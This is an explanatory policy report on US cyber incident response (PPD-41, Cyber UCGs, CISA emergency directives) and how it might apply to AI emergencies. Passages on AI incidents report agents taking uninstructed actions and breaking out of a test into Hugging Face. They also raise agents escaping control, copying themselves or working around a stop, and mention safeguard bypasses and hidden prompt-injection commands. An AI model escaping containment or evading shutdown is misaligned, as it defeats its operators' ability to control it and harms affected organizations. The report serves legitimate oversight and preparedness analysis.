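# US cyber incident response as a model for a national AI emergency response

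## What a national incident response does, and why cyber is the model for AI

A national incident response is the standing arrangement by which a government and companies deal with a sudden harmful event. It determines who is told, who takes charge, who stops the event and who repairs the damage. The United States has had one for large cyber incidents since July 2016, when President Obama issued Presidential Policy Directive 41 (PPD-41), which sets out how federal agencies respond together. It has nothing comparable for artificial intelligence. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House asked the government to work AI into "existing incident response doctrine" and did not ask for a separate system. Raunak and Cihon (2026) presented this passage in *AI Incident Management* at a workshop at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards body. Much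 federal planning for AI emergencies therefore starts from the cyber arrangement, so the response to an AI emergency would depend largely on what that arrangement allows agencies and companies to do.

### The stages of a response, and who carries them out

A response to almost any emergency involves six jobs, roughly in this order:

1. Someone learns of the incident, and word reaches people who can act on it.
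2. Someone judges its severity, since a stolen laptop and a dead power grid call for different people and different sums of money.
3. The responders settle who leads.
4. They contain it. Containment means stopping an incident from spreading, before anyone removes its cause and restores service.
5. They remove the cause and restore service.
6. They review what happened and change whatever let it happen.

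Several federal bodies do these jobs in a cyber incident. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps defend civilian federal networks and privately owned infrastructure. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) investigates and disrupts whoever is behind an intrusion. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence oversees the intelligence agencies and pools what they know about an attacker. Each sector agency looks after one kind of infrastructure, as the Energy Department does for electricity and the Treasury does for banking.

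In 2016, the Department of Homeland Security explained the split between asset response and threat response by comparing a cyber incident to arson, in a message that Government Technology reproduced. Asset response is like firefighters helping the victim save the building, while threat response is like the police going after the arsonist. The department added that no single agency "possesses all of the authorities, capabilities, and expertise" to deal with a significant incident.

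That is why a national plan devotes much more space than a technical manual to settling who leads. NIST (2025) revised the main federal manual, Special Publication 800-61, to fit its general cybersecurity framework. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, told the NIST workshop that the manual is for the incident response teams of individual organizations. A single company has a chief executive, but a dozen companies and five agencies have no one person in charge of them all.

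The newest federal guide for AI follows the outline of cyber incident response. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), groups ten voluntary practices into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI, a term that ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* traces to a recent executive order on agencies' official communications.) Under the guide, developers should verify and strengthen containment before they let AI agents run again. The ninth practice, notifying the government, is also voluntary.

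### Sharing, coordination and direction

People use "response" to mean three different kinds of dealings between agencies and companies. Information sharing means passing warnings, evidence or advice to others, who are free to act on it or not, as when a neighbor tells the street about a burglary. Coordination means agreeing on who does what, with each body keeping its own powers. At a road accident, for example, the police close the lane while the ambulance crew treats the injured, and neither takes orders from the other. Direction means giving an order that the recipient must follow by law, as when a fire marshal closes an overcrowded nightclub.

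Incident reporting laws require companies to report, but they give the agency that receives the report no power over the incident unless another law supplies it. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, makes a similar point. It describes sharing as continuous and in every direction, reporting as one-way, from industry to an authority within a set time after the event, and response as happening in real time. It warns against assuming that reporting mandates can replace the capacity to respond. The Forum's members would have to file the reports, so it has an interest in urging caution about mandates. But The Future Society, a policy organization that wants more government capacity, raises the same concern. It points out that California, New York and the EU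 now require AI incident reports, yet no federal plan covers what happens when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold.

### Which legal instruments can bind a company

The legal instrument an agency acts under determines whether it can order a company to do something or only ask. A statute, which is an act of Congress, can bind private companies directly, with penalties for those that disobey. It stays in force until Congress changes it or a court strikes it down.

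A presidential directive is a written instruction from the president. *Executive Orders* (Richards 2021) explains that it has legal force only where it rests on a power that the Constitution or Congress has given him. In 1952, President Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary to take over the country's steel mills ahead of a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do so. Courts still use the three-part test of presidential power that Justice Jackson wrote in that case. According to the Justice Department's *Legal Effectiveness of a Presidential Directive, as Compared to an Executive Order*, a directive has the same legal effect as an executive order, and both remain in force after a change of administration. A later president can usually revoke either.

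Presidents typically address executive orders to federal officials. The orders affect private citizens indirectly, when those officials change how they apply the law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Directives* (2019). The report identifies "Presidential Policy Directive" as the Obama administration's name for its national security directives. PPD-41, one of these directives, similarly assigns work to the FBI and Homeland Security, and a software company that ignores it breaks no law.

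A company can decline to sign a voluntary agreement and, unless the text amounts to an enforceable contract, can withdraw later. A single document can also be binding on agencies and voluntary for companies. The executive order on advanced AI of June 2, 2026 told agencies to develop a framework under which developers may give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The agencies had to build the framework, but developers don't have to use it. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that the order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. Making such reviews compulsory would normally take legislation, and Representative Josh Gottheimer responded with a bill to do so.

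### What counts as an AI incident, and when it becomes an emergency

Cyber law defines an incident by its target, as an event that jeopardizes a computer system or the information on it, or violates the rules that protect them. Federal planners first applied this approach to AI with few changes. The working definition that NIST shares with CISA's AI playbook covers events that threaten an AI system, the systems it supports, or the data they hold, such as stealing a model or poisoning its training data. This definition covers AI as the victim but omits two other roles that Nelson pointed out: a deceiver, which might write a more convincing phishing email, and a force multiplier, which might run an attacker's whole campaign.

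Raunak and Cihon proposed a second category, "AI-induced incidents", to cover what the first one misses. In these incidents, the use or malfunction of an AI system causes harm. The category is very wide, and their examples range from helping a criminal build a bioweapon to encouraging a user's delusions. At the same workshop, Sean McGregor, founder of the AI Incident Database, divided it into deliberate misuse and accidents.

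Neither scheme dealt much with AI agents (systems that take actions as well as producing text) doing things nobody asked for. In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA introduced the term "control incident" for cases where an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. If a hacker hides commands in a web page and the agent obeys them, the agencies count the action as instructed, and so not as the primary cause of a control incident. They explicitly distinguish control incidents, where the AI system is the source, from incidents under cyber law, where the system is the target. The harm need not involve computers, since an agent might make unauthorized payments or move machinery.

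An AI incident is an event in which an attack on an AI system, or its misuse or failure, causes or threatens harm. Failure includes the system acting outside its instructions. A single event can be two kinds of incident. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This was a control incident for OpenAI, the originating developer (the AI company whose system caused the incident), and a cyber incident for Hugging Face, the affected entity (the organization whose systems it harmed).

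An AI emergency is an AI incident whose harm, spread or speed exceeds what the companies involved can handle alone. A company can correct a chatbot that gives thousands of people bad tax advice, but no company can get back a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, after a foreign government steals them. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes three scenarios, which are the theft of model weights (an attack), an AI system that escapes human control (uninstructed action), and users who get past a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons (misuse). Wasil and colleagues define emergencies a little differently, as time-sensitive threats to national security. They chose scenarios they considered plausible but did not estimate the probability of any of them.

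### Why planners reach for the cyber model

Cyber is the model for AI partly because governments already have playbooks for a cyberattack on critical infrastructure and, as The Future Society complains, almost none for AI. The similarities between the two fields are a better reason. AI agents use the same networks, cloud accounts and passwords as people do, so an agent that goes astray may first show up as an intrusion at a company other than its developer. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts how Hugging Face had already stopped an intruder before anyone there knew that it came from an AI developer. Private firms also run most of the networks and nearly all of the most capable AI systems, and the government can do little in either field without their staff and records. Speed is another reason, since an intrusion can cross a continent before anyone makes the first phone call, whereas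 a flood gives some warning.

Cyber incident response is one of several possible models for AI. Wasil and colleagues drew on counter-terrorism and pandemic planning as well as cybersecurity. China went further and included AI in its general emergency planning. Its national emergency response plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

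Some of the more than 400 participants in NIST's own workshop doubted how well the cyber model fits AI, warning that automated attacks and agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react. The agency's report on the event, quoted in MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, concludes that the usual response cycle "may fracture or be incomplete" when applied to AI. A cyber team can often contain an infection by cutting one machine off the network, but participants said an agent with access to many tools and services may carry on elsewhere, according to findings summarized in ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Investigation is also difficult because an AI system may behave differently when someone reruns the same conditions. These are practitioners' judgments rather than test results, but NIST has taken them seriously enough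 to plan a revision of its manual. The plan to cover cyber incidents involving AI is firmer than the plan for a second part on misuse and malfunction, which is so far only a possibility.

### Who could halt an AI system

No single American body can halt an AI system, for both practical and legal reasons. One company may train a model, a second may run it on its servers, a third may build it into a product, and a customer may then give it passwords. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, argues that stopping a system at one of these points can leave the activity running at another, and that a capable enough system may work around the stop. No federal statute specifies who may halt an AI system, nor does the June 2026 executive order, and state AI laws require reports, assessments or disclosures. The AI Kill Switch Act would give Homeland Security a shutdown power, but it was still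 in committee in late November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

A statute might not be enough. Perez examined 1,213 recorded incidents of AI harm and found that nobody stopped the system in about 80 percent of them. Where someone could have stopped it but nobody did, what was missing was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly technical for physical harms and for agents. Two language models coded the incidents, so the percentages deserve some caution, but the pattern suggests that stopping agents would take new technical means as well as legal authority.

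Four questions clarify any particular case, whatever terms are used to describe it: who is told, who decides, who must obey, and under what law? Two episodes from June 2026 show why all four are necessary. The Commerce Department, citing a known way around the safeguards on two Anthropic models, ordered the company to bar foreign nationals from both. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. That same month the government asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6, and OpenAI complied under protest. In both cases the government had been told enough to worry, and a company held back a model. But Commerce made the decision for Anthropic, which had to obey. The export-control directive it used has not been published, and Perez notes that its legal basis remains unstated. OpenAI made its own decision about a request backed only by voluntary agreements.

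## The 2016 presidential directive on cyber incidents

President Obama signed PPD-41, the *Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination*, on July 26, 2016, a few days after WikiLeaks published emails that hackers had taken from the Democratic National Committee. The directive names the federal agencies that respond to a cyber incident and picks a leader for each part of the work. It gives the agencies no new power over companies or over each other.

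Parts of PPD-41 apply to every cyber incident, whether the victim is a federal department or a private firm. For example, the first agency to learn of an incident must quickly tell other agencies. But most of the arrangements it sets up apply only to the small share of incidents serious enough to count as "significant".

### Which events count

Under PPD-41, a cyber incident is an event "occurring on or conducted through a computer network" that actually or imminently endangers the integrity, confidentiality or availability of a computer system, the information on it, or the infrastructure it controls. Integrity means the system and its data are correct and unaltered, confidentiality means only authorized people can see them, and availability means they work when people need them. A spy who copies a hospital's records breaches their confidentiality, and ransomware that locks the records takes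 away their availability. A weakness that an attacker could exploit may also count as an incident.

A significant cyber incident is one that is "likely to result in demonstrable harm" to national security, foreign relations, the economy, public confidence, civil liberties, or public health and safety. Officials can treat several related incidents as one, so a hundred small break-ins by the same group may qualify together. Under the White House's *Annex to the Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016), an incident on a federal network is automatically significant if it is a "major incident" under the 2014 law on federal information security.

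Neither definition requires an attacker. PPD-41's opening paragraph lists malfunction, human error and acts of nature alongside malicious activity as dangers to networks, so an accident can qualify. But much of the rest of the directive assumes an adversary, so it does not fit some AI incidents well.

### Who leads which part of the work

PPD-41 divides the response into "lines of effort" that run at the same time:

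- The Justice Department leads threat response, the pursuit of whoever is behind the incident, through the FBI and a joint task force of cyber investigators.
- The Department of Homeland Security leads asset response, the technical help for the victim, now through CISA, which Congress created in 2018.
- The Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads intelligence support, which includes finding the gaps in what the government knows about the threat.
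- The victim's own response covers keeping its business running and dealing with customers, lawyers and the press. A federal agency does this for itself. When the victim is a private company, the government "typically will not play a role".

The directive gives threat response to the FBI on the grounds that there will often be at least a possibility that a foreign state is involved in a significant incident. That reasoning suits a Russian intelligence operation, but it applies much less well to an AI agent that has strayed from its instructions, because there may be nobody for the FBI to pursue.

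Military and intelligence networks have separate arrangements. The annex makes the Secretary of Defense responsible for threat and asset response on the military's network and the Director of National Intelligence responsible for both on the intelligence agencies' systems. For civilian infrastructure, the sector agency also takes part in the response and generally leads the government's effort to understand how the incident is affecting the company's operations.

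### How a Cyber UCG forms and dissolves

Two bodies coordinate the response to a significant incident. The permanent one, the Cyber Response Group, is a White House committee that meets regularly under the president's cybersecurity coordinator or an equivalent official. According to the annex, its usual members are senior people from the State, Treasury, Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the main intelligence and investigative agencies. The group works on policy. It receives updates on incidents, settles disputes referred from lower levels, and drafts options for more senior officials. The Federal Communications Commission, an independent regulator, takes part only if the chair invites it and only to the extent the commission thinks its legal duties allow.

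The Cyber Unified Coordination Group (Cyber UCG) is the temporary group of agencies that manages one significant incident from day to day. PPD-41 provides for its formation in any of these circumstances:

1. The Cyber Response Group orders it, or one of two more senior committees of the National Security Council does. These are the Principals Committee, made up of cabinet-level officials, and the Deputies Committee, made up of their deputies.
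2. Two or more of the agencies that generally sit on the Cyber Response Group ask for it.
3. A significant incident hits infrastructure that the Secretary of Homeland Security has identified as especially critical, meaning that a cyber incident there could reasonably cause catastrophic regional or national effects.

A Cyber UCG must form in the third case, whether or not any agency asks for one. A victim, a software company or a state governor can urge the government to form one but cannot trigger it.

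The group normally consists of the lead agencies for threat response, asset response and intelligence support, plus the agencies for any affected sectors. It can also bring in other agencies, states, foreign governments and companies. Agencies responding to the incident must assign senior executives, staff and resources to it. Under the annex, the group makes sure all relevant agencies are included, coordinates tasks and priorities, shares information among its members, and keeps public statements consistent. If the incident also has physical effects, such as a flood from a hacked dam, the Cyber UCG forms a combined group with whoever is managing those effects.

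A Cyber UCG dissolves when the work no longer needs the powers or resources of more than one agency, or when agencies no longer need their "enhanced coordination procedures" for threat and asset response. These procedures are surge plans for incidents that exceed an agency's normal capacity, with a named senior executive and extra staff and space set aside. After the UCG dissolves, the chair of the Cyber Response Group orders a review of the UCG's performance, with a report due within 30 days. Agencies are then supposed to change their plans where the report shows a need.

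### The severity scale

On the day it issued the directive, the White House also released a six-level severity scale so that all agencies would rate incidents the same way. The *National Cyber Incident Response Plan* (2016), which CISA publishes, gives the wording of each level and treats anything rated 3 or higher as a significant cyber incident. The middle levels all refer to roughly the same national interests as the directive: public health or safety, national and economic security, foreign relations, civil liberties and, at most of these levels, public confidence.

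| Level | Name | Meaning | Significant under PPD-41? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Emergency | Imminent threat to large-scale infrastructure services, the security of the government, or American lives | Yes |
| 4 | Severe | Likely to have a significant impact on the listed interests | Yes |
| 3 | High | Likely to have a demonstrable impact on them | Yes |
| 2 | Medium | May have an impact on them | No |
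| 1 | Low | Unlikely to have an impact on them | No |
| 0 | (none given) | An unsubstantiated or inconsequential event | No |

The cyber severity scale runs in the opposite direction from the one used for natural disasters. Level 1 is the highest level of activation at the federal center that coordinates disaster response, so it signifies a catastrophe for a hurricane but a minor event for a cyber incident. The 2016 plan prints the two scales side by side.

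The scale separates its levels with words such as "demonstrable" and "significant", not numbers of victims or dollars. CISSM's *Categorizing and Assessing the Severity of Disruptive Cyber Events* (2019), a policy brief from a security studies center at the University of Maryland, objected that PPD-41 neither separates different types of incident nor supplies a standard method for ranking them. CISA has filled some of this gap. Under its *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* (2023), it calculates a score from the details that agencies report, and the score corresponds to the levels of the scale. The most consequential ratings still depend on judgment. Under the 2016 plan, the federal cyber centers for the three lead agencies make a joint assessment and may ask the affected industry for its view.

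The rating also has few automatic effects. It indicates how urgent an incident is and how senior the people handling it should be, but a Level 3 rating does not by itself create a Cyber UCG or give the government any power over a company. People who propose severity thresholds for AI sometimes hope the thresholds will trigger such steps automatically, but the cyber scale is not a precedent for that.

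### The National Cyber Incident Response Plan

The directive gave Homeland Security 180 days to write a national plan, which a 2014 statute also required. The 2016 plan explains how agencies, states and companies should fit into the structure. It is expressly not an operational plan, so it contains no instructions for, say, a hospital responding to a cyberattack.

The plan adds that companies take part in a Cyber UCG voluntarily, and that seats are for firms with real responsibility or capability in that particular incident. Their representatives should be able to approve a joint action plan and commit their firm's resources to it. The plan also anticipates bringing in large technology companies that are not victims, because they run systems that others depend on. Their role is probably the closest the cyber arrangement comes to a seat for an AI developer.

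The plan was out of date by 2023, and that year's national cybersecurity strategy called for a new one. CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024), a draft for public comment, kept the structure of PPD-41 and clarified who decides what. For example, the agencies in the Cyber Response Group would set an incident's severity by consensus, and the National Security Council would decide if they disagreed. The draft would apply from Level 2, before an incident counts as significant. It also took account of a fund that Congress had set up for cyber emergencies. The Secretary of Homeland Security can open the fund by declaring a significant incident if other resources are likely to fall short. The declaration lapses after 120 days unless the secretary renews it.

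The draft is voluntary for everyone outside the federal government. CISA officials told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that they meant it as a general outline rather than a strict instruction manual. Comments closed on February 14, 2025, according to CISA's web page *The National Cyber Incident Response Plan (NCIRP)*, where the document was still labeled a draft that August. No final version appears to have followed, which leaves the 2016 plan, written before CISA existed, as the latest finished one.

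### Whether the group can direct anyone

A Cyber UCG can coordinate agencies and companies but cannot direct them. Under PPD-41, the group is intended to produce unity of effort and "not to alter agency authorities". Unless the agency heads agree otherwise, each agency keeps operational control of its own people and equipment, so the FBI, for example, can't order CISA's technicians off a server.

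The directive requires agencies to take part, send senior people and keep surge plans ready. Disputes between members go up to the Cyber Response Group, which the 2024 draft describes as providing "White House-level direction on priorities". An agency head who still objected would in practice be arguing with the president, whose authority over the executive branch comes from the Constitution rather than PPD-41.

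The rule on restarting federal systems shows how much control the directive leaves to owners. If an intrusion has spread through several agencies and one of them wants to turn its payment system back on, the lead agencies for threat and asset response and the White House budget office must give it a joint written recommendation, with any conditions they think necessary. But under the annex, the decision "rests with the owning Federal agency", so the agency can restart the system even if the recommendation is to wait.

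Companies have even more freedom, since they can decline to join the group, or join and ignore its advice. Federal responders also "generally will defer to affected entities" on whether and how to tell other affected companies and the public. If the government has a strong interest in making its own statement, responders coordinate with the victim as far as possible.

### The SolarWinds response

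The best-known test of the arrangement came in December 2020. Hackers had slipped malicious code into updates for Orion, SolarWinds' widely used network management software, and about 18,000 customers received them. The government learned of the campaign because FireEye, a private security firm, found the hackers in its own network and traced the intrusion to Orion. FireEye published its findings on December 13.

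CISA ordered civilian federal agencies to disconnect the affected software that same day, under a separate statute. On December 16, the FBI, CISA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence jointly announced that they had formed a Cyber UCG under PPD-41, and the NSA supported it. The members divided the work much as the directive sets out. The FBI identified victims and gathered evidence, CISA issued technical guidance and helped agencies look for the hackers, and the intelligence agencies worked to identify who was responsible.

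On January 5, 2021, the four agencies said that the hackers were "likely Russian in origin" and that they had found fewer than ten federal agencies where the hackers had gone beyond their initial foothold. By mid-February the White House had counted nine agencies and about 100 companies. On April 15 it formally blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service and imposed sanctions. It stood the group down four days later.

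The group brought the agencies together within days and gave the public a single account of what had happened. The measures with legal force came from CISA, which issued the disconnection order under its own powers, and from the president, who imposed the sanctions. The order covered only civilian federal agencies, and the group could only urge the thousands of companies running the same software to disconnect it. In a January 2022 review of the federal response, the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, reported that differences in how well agencies preserved their data had limited the evidence available. It also found that sharing information between agencies was often slow and difficult, although speeding this up is one of the main purposes of a Cyber UCG.

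### Later groups

The government formed a second Cyber UCG in March 2021, while the one for SolarWinds was still running, after hackers began breaking into organizations through flaws in Microsoft Exchange, a widely used email server. The White House invited private companies to take part, which it described as a first. Many owners of infected servers were slow to clean them, and in April the FBI removed the hackers' access tools from hundreds of privately owned machines without asking the owners first. The Cyber UCG had no power to approve the removal, so the FBI had to get a warrant from a federal court.

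Another group formed in October 2024, after Chinese hackers known as Salt Typhoon broke into American telephone and internet companies. By the end of the year the White House had counted nine victims, and CISA could not predict when the hackers would be fully removed. That work fell to the companies because they owned the networks. In January 2025 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that a 1994 wiretapping law required carriers to secure their networks, but it withdrew the ruling that November. In both cases, any power to compel a company had to come from outside PPD-41.

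### Arguments for and against a group without command

Speed is a large part of the case for this design. Agencies can join a group quickly when they keep all their powers, and the president could set up the system without new legislation. Creating an agency with command over the FBI, the intelligence agencies and the owners of private networks would have taken years of argument, and Congress might never have approved it.

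Companies' trust matters at least as much. Under the 2016 plan, the government expects to learn of significant incidents often from victims or industry bodies that volunteer the information. A company that feared losing control of its systems, or having the government publicize its breach, would have good reason to consult its lawyers before reporting. The government promises to defer to victims partly so that they will keep reporting incidents.

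Critics can point to how much the directive leaves open. Ellen Nakashima of the *Washington Post*, in a report excerpted in CircleID's *United States Issues Cyber Incident Coordination Policy* (2016), noted that the directive does not discuss whether the government should respond to an attack with sanctions, indictments or public blame. The government has to decide that each time, and in the SolarWinds case it took four months. Sending disputes up to the White House also takes time. That delay may be tolerable when spies have already been hidden in a network for most of a year, but it would be much less so if an AI agent were copying itself to new machines in the meantime.

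The trust argument seems right for ordinary cyber incidents, where the company is a victim and, like the government, mostly wants the intruder gone. It is weaker for an AI incident in which the company's own system is the intruder. The developer may know more than anyone about what happened, but also have the most to lose from disclosing it or from switching off a profitable model. PPD-41 has no category for such a developer, and its deference to affected entities may not cover one.

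### Whether PPD-41 is still in force

In March 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14239, *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness*, which aims to shift responsibility for emergencies toward states, localities and individuals. It ordered a review of "all national preparedness and response policies" within 240 days. PPD-41 is not among the five policies it listed that the review should include.

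The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Trump EO Aims to Streamline Critical Infrastructure Resilience* concludes from the list that PPD-41 is outside the review and that policy on significant cyber incidents will not change. That conclusion is slightly too firm, because the order covers "all" such policies and gives the five as examples, so the reviewers could have looked at PPD-41 too. But the review produces only recommendations to the president, and the order revokes nothing. PPD-41 is very likely still in force, since no public record shows that any president has revoked or replaced it, though presidents don't publish all of their national security directives.

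The policies around it are less settled. The order does name the general directives on domestic incidents and national preparedness, which the 2024 draft plan relies on to connect the cyber response with the response to physical damage. Wiley Connect's *Trump EO on Preparedness and Resilience Could Signal Major Shifts in Federal Role*, a law firm's analysis, lists the draft among the documents that the review could force agencies to change, which may help explain why CISA never finished it. The firm also notes that a 2024 memorandum replaced the critical infrastructure directive that the annex uses for its list of sector agencies. That memorandum is now under review as well.

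The review has slowly produced some results. By October 2026, CISA was describing its new five-year strategy as supporting the National Resilience Strategy that the order had called for, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Issues 2030 Strategy to Bolster National Cyber Defense*. CISA was also still helping the White House with a national risk register that had been due in November 2025. PPD-41's instructions are still valid today, though some of the names in them are out of date.

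### How the definition fits AI incidents

Whether any of these arrangements are available in an AI emergency depends first on whether the event is a cyber incident. The answer is quite different in each of three cases.

An AI agent that breaks into another company's network, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, causes a cyber incident under PPD-41. The agent acts through a computer network and breaches confidentiality as soon as it reads data it has no permission to see. The definition applies regardless of who acted or why, so it covers an agent that nobody instructed just as it covers a human hacker. Whether the incident is significant depends on the likely harm to the country. A break-in at one firm's test server would probably not qualify, but a break-in by the same agent to the control systems of several power companies would.

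A Cyber UCG could then form, but its roles would fit badly. The FBI would lead the pursuit of an adversary who might not exist. The originating developer's staff would be best able to stop the agent, because they can cut off its computing power and read its logs. The group could invite the developer to join, but the developer could refuse.

A faulty model update that disrupts hospitals is a closer call. Suppose a company updates the model behind a patient records system and the system stops working in 200 hospitals. The records are no longer available, which satisfies the definition even though the cause was a mistake. The incident would very likely count as significant because patients in many cities would be at risk. CISA could lead asset response, and the Department of Health and Human Services would join as the sector's agency. Little threat response would be needed once investigators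 had ruled out an attack.

Now suppose the system stays available after the update and no confidential data is exposed, but it starts recommending the wrong doses. One could argue that the wrong doses mean the integrity of the information has failed. One could also argue that the model is working as the company built it and is a defective medical product. The text supports either reading, and agencies could lose hours deciding between them. In both versions of the scenario, the plan covers only the cyber side of the event. Care for the patients would come under the general arrangements for domestic emergencies.

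An incident in which an AI model gives someone dangerous help with a biological weapon falls outside the directive's definition of a cyber incident. The conversation takes place over a network and may lead to people being harmed, but it does not endanger the integrity, confidentiality or availability of any computer system.

The directive's definition of a cyber incident includes weaknesses in a system's "internal controls" that a threat source could exploit. A trick that gets past a model's safeguards resembles such a weakness, so a lawyer might argue that PPD-41 applies. The argument is weak, because the rest of the definition is about protecting computers and information. Even if it succeeded, it would not help much. It would put CISA in charge of helping the developer fix its safeguards, while the urgent job would be to find the user and whatever the user was making. The president could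 still call the same agencies together, along with the health and biodefense agencies, without relying on PPD-41. But they would have to work out who leads what during the emergency, which the directive settled for cyber incidents in 2016.

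## CISA's binding orders to federal agencies

CISA can order civilian federal agencies to secure or disconnect their computer systems, and the law requires them to comply. Because this power comes from a statute, passed in 2014 and expanded in 2015, CISA can use it whether or not a Cyber UCG exists. It is the clearest example of a power to give orders in the federal cyber system, but it applies only within the government.

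### Two kinds of directive

Under Title 44 of the U.S. Code, a binding operational directive is a standing rule that CISA can issue without waiting for an incident. For example, it can require agencies to report incidents or to fix known flaws by a deadline. Directives implement the security policies of the White House budget office, whose director can revise or repeal any that depart from those policies.

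The Secretary of Homeland Security may issue an emergency directive in response to a "known or reasonably suspected" threat, vulnerability or incident that substantially threatens an agency's information security. Through the directive, the Secretary may order the head of the agency to take "any lawful action" in operating its information systems, including those a contractor runs for it. A separate statute delegates this power to CISA's director.

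Congress requires each emergency directive to state its reasons and duration, use the least intrusive means possible, and last for the shortest practicable period. The secretary must report to Congress every year on how the department has used this power.

In 2015, Congress allowed the secretary to use the department's own intrusion-prevention tools on an agency's systems if a threat is imminent and even an emergency directive would probably come too late. The secretary must make that decision personally, warn the agency first and tell Congress within seven days.

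### Who must obey, and who checks

The directives bind civilian agencies in the executive branch. They don't cover national security systems, which include those used for intelligence work, codebreaking, weapons and the command of troops. They also don't cover other military and intelligence systems whose compromise would have a "debilitating impact" on the mission. A 2022 presidential memorandum gave the NSA a similar power over national security systems, so at least two agencies would have to issue orders to cover the whole government.

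CISA's directives do not bind private companies, even those in critical industries such as electricity and banking. A contractor that runs a system for an agency may have to follow a directive, but that obligation usually comes from its contract.

CISA relies mainly on agencies' own reports to check compliance. It also scans their internet-facing systems and collects data from monitoring tools on their networks. Since 2021 the law has allowed it to hunt for threats inside agency systems without advance notice or permission.

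Agencies must follow CISA's binding directives, but the penalties for failing to do so are weak. A 2021 directive on known flaws required agencies to report their progress but did not penalize those that missed deadlines, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. The White House budget office can pressure an agency through its funding, but nobody can fine the agency as a regulator might fine a company.

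### Emergency Directive 21-01

CISA issued its order to disconnect SolarWinds Orion on the night of Sunday, December 13, 2020. It was only the fifth emergency directive in CISA's history, according to ClearanceJobs' *Pull the Plug* (2020). CISA's *ED 21-01* set out the work in this order:

1. Agencies with trained staff had to copy the memory or disks of the affected machines first, to preserve evidence.
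2. All affected agencies had to disconnect or power down the listed versions of Orion immediately. They also had to block outside traffic to and from the machines it ran on and remove any accounts the hackers controlled.
3. By noon on Monday, agencies had to report any signs of a break-in, including a malicious file that CISA identified by its digital fingerprint.
4. By the same deadline, each department's chief information officer had to attest that the affected devices were off.

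CISA described disconnecting Orion as the only known way to reduce the danger. It also barred agencies from reinstalling Orion with SolarWinds' patches until CISA gave further guidance. This left agencies without a tool they used to monitor their own networks.

CISA made the order more precise as it learned more. On December 18, it narrowed the list of affected versions. On January 6, 2021, it let agencies resume using the software if they ran a fixed version that the NSA had examined and met a list of security conditions. Agencies where the hackers had gone beyond their initial foothold had to keep the affected machines disconnected and consult CISA before reconnecting them. In April, CISA gave those agencies until July 16 to carry out detailed instructions for removing the hackers.

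Compliance with the first step looks very good. Brandon Wales, CISA's acting director, told a Senate committee that 100 percent of the agencies that had reported using an affected version of Orion complied within 72 hours (Wales 2021). But the deadline was noon the next day, so the figure does not show how many agencies met it. It also leaves out any agency that failed to find or report its copies of Orion.

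The later steps went more slowly. In June 2021 several agencies still had work to finish under the directive, according to a Government Accountability Office report quoted by House Oversight Democrats (2022). Six agencies told the auditors that they could not produce and keep enough data to work out what had happened on their networks. An agency that can disconnect a product within days of an order may still lack the skills and records it needs to remove an intruder.

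CISA did not retire the SolarWinds directive until January 2026, when it also closed nine others. CISA said that agencies had finished the required actions or that a standing directive now covered those actions, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Sunsets SolarWinds, Nine Other Emergency Directives*.

### Binding Operational Directive 26-04

The current standing order on software flaws is Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which CISA issued on June 10, 2026. In its announcement, CISA (2026) warned that AI may further shorten the time between the release of a patch and attackers' first use of the flaw. The directive replaced two older ones and asks agencies four questions about each flaw:

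- Can people outside the agency reach the machine over the internet?
- Is the flaw in CISA's catalog of those that hackers are known to have exploited?
- Could an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Would the attack give partial or total control of the machine?

The answers set the deadline. Most deadlines range from 3 to 60 days, but some low-risk flaws can wait until the next major upgrade, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, a law firm's summary. In the most urgent cases, the agency must also check whether someone has already broken in, because a patch does not remove an intruder.

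The catalog lets CISA act without drafting a new order each time. When CISA adds a flaw, agencies with that flaw on their machines must fix it by a deadline. The directive's text, reproduced in Red Sky Alliance's *Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, also requires agencies to report automatically through a federal dashboard or by hand at set intervals. A similar list of dangerous AI models could save hours in an emergency. The existing catalog would not serve this purpose because it lists identified software flaws, and a model can behave dangerously without one.

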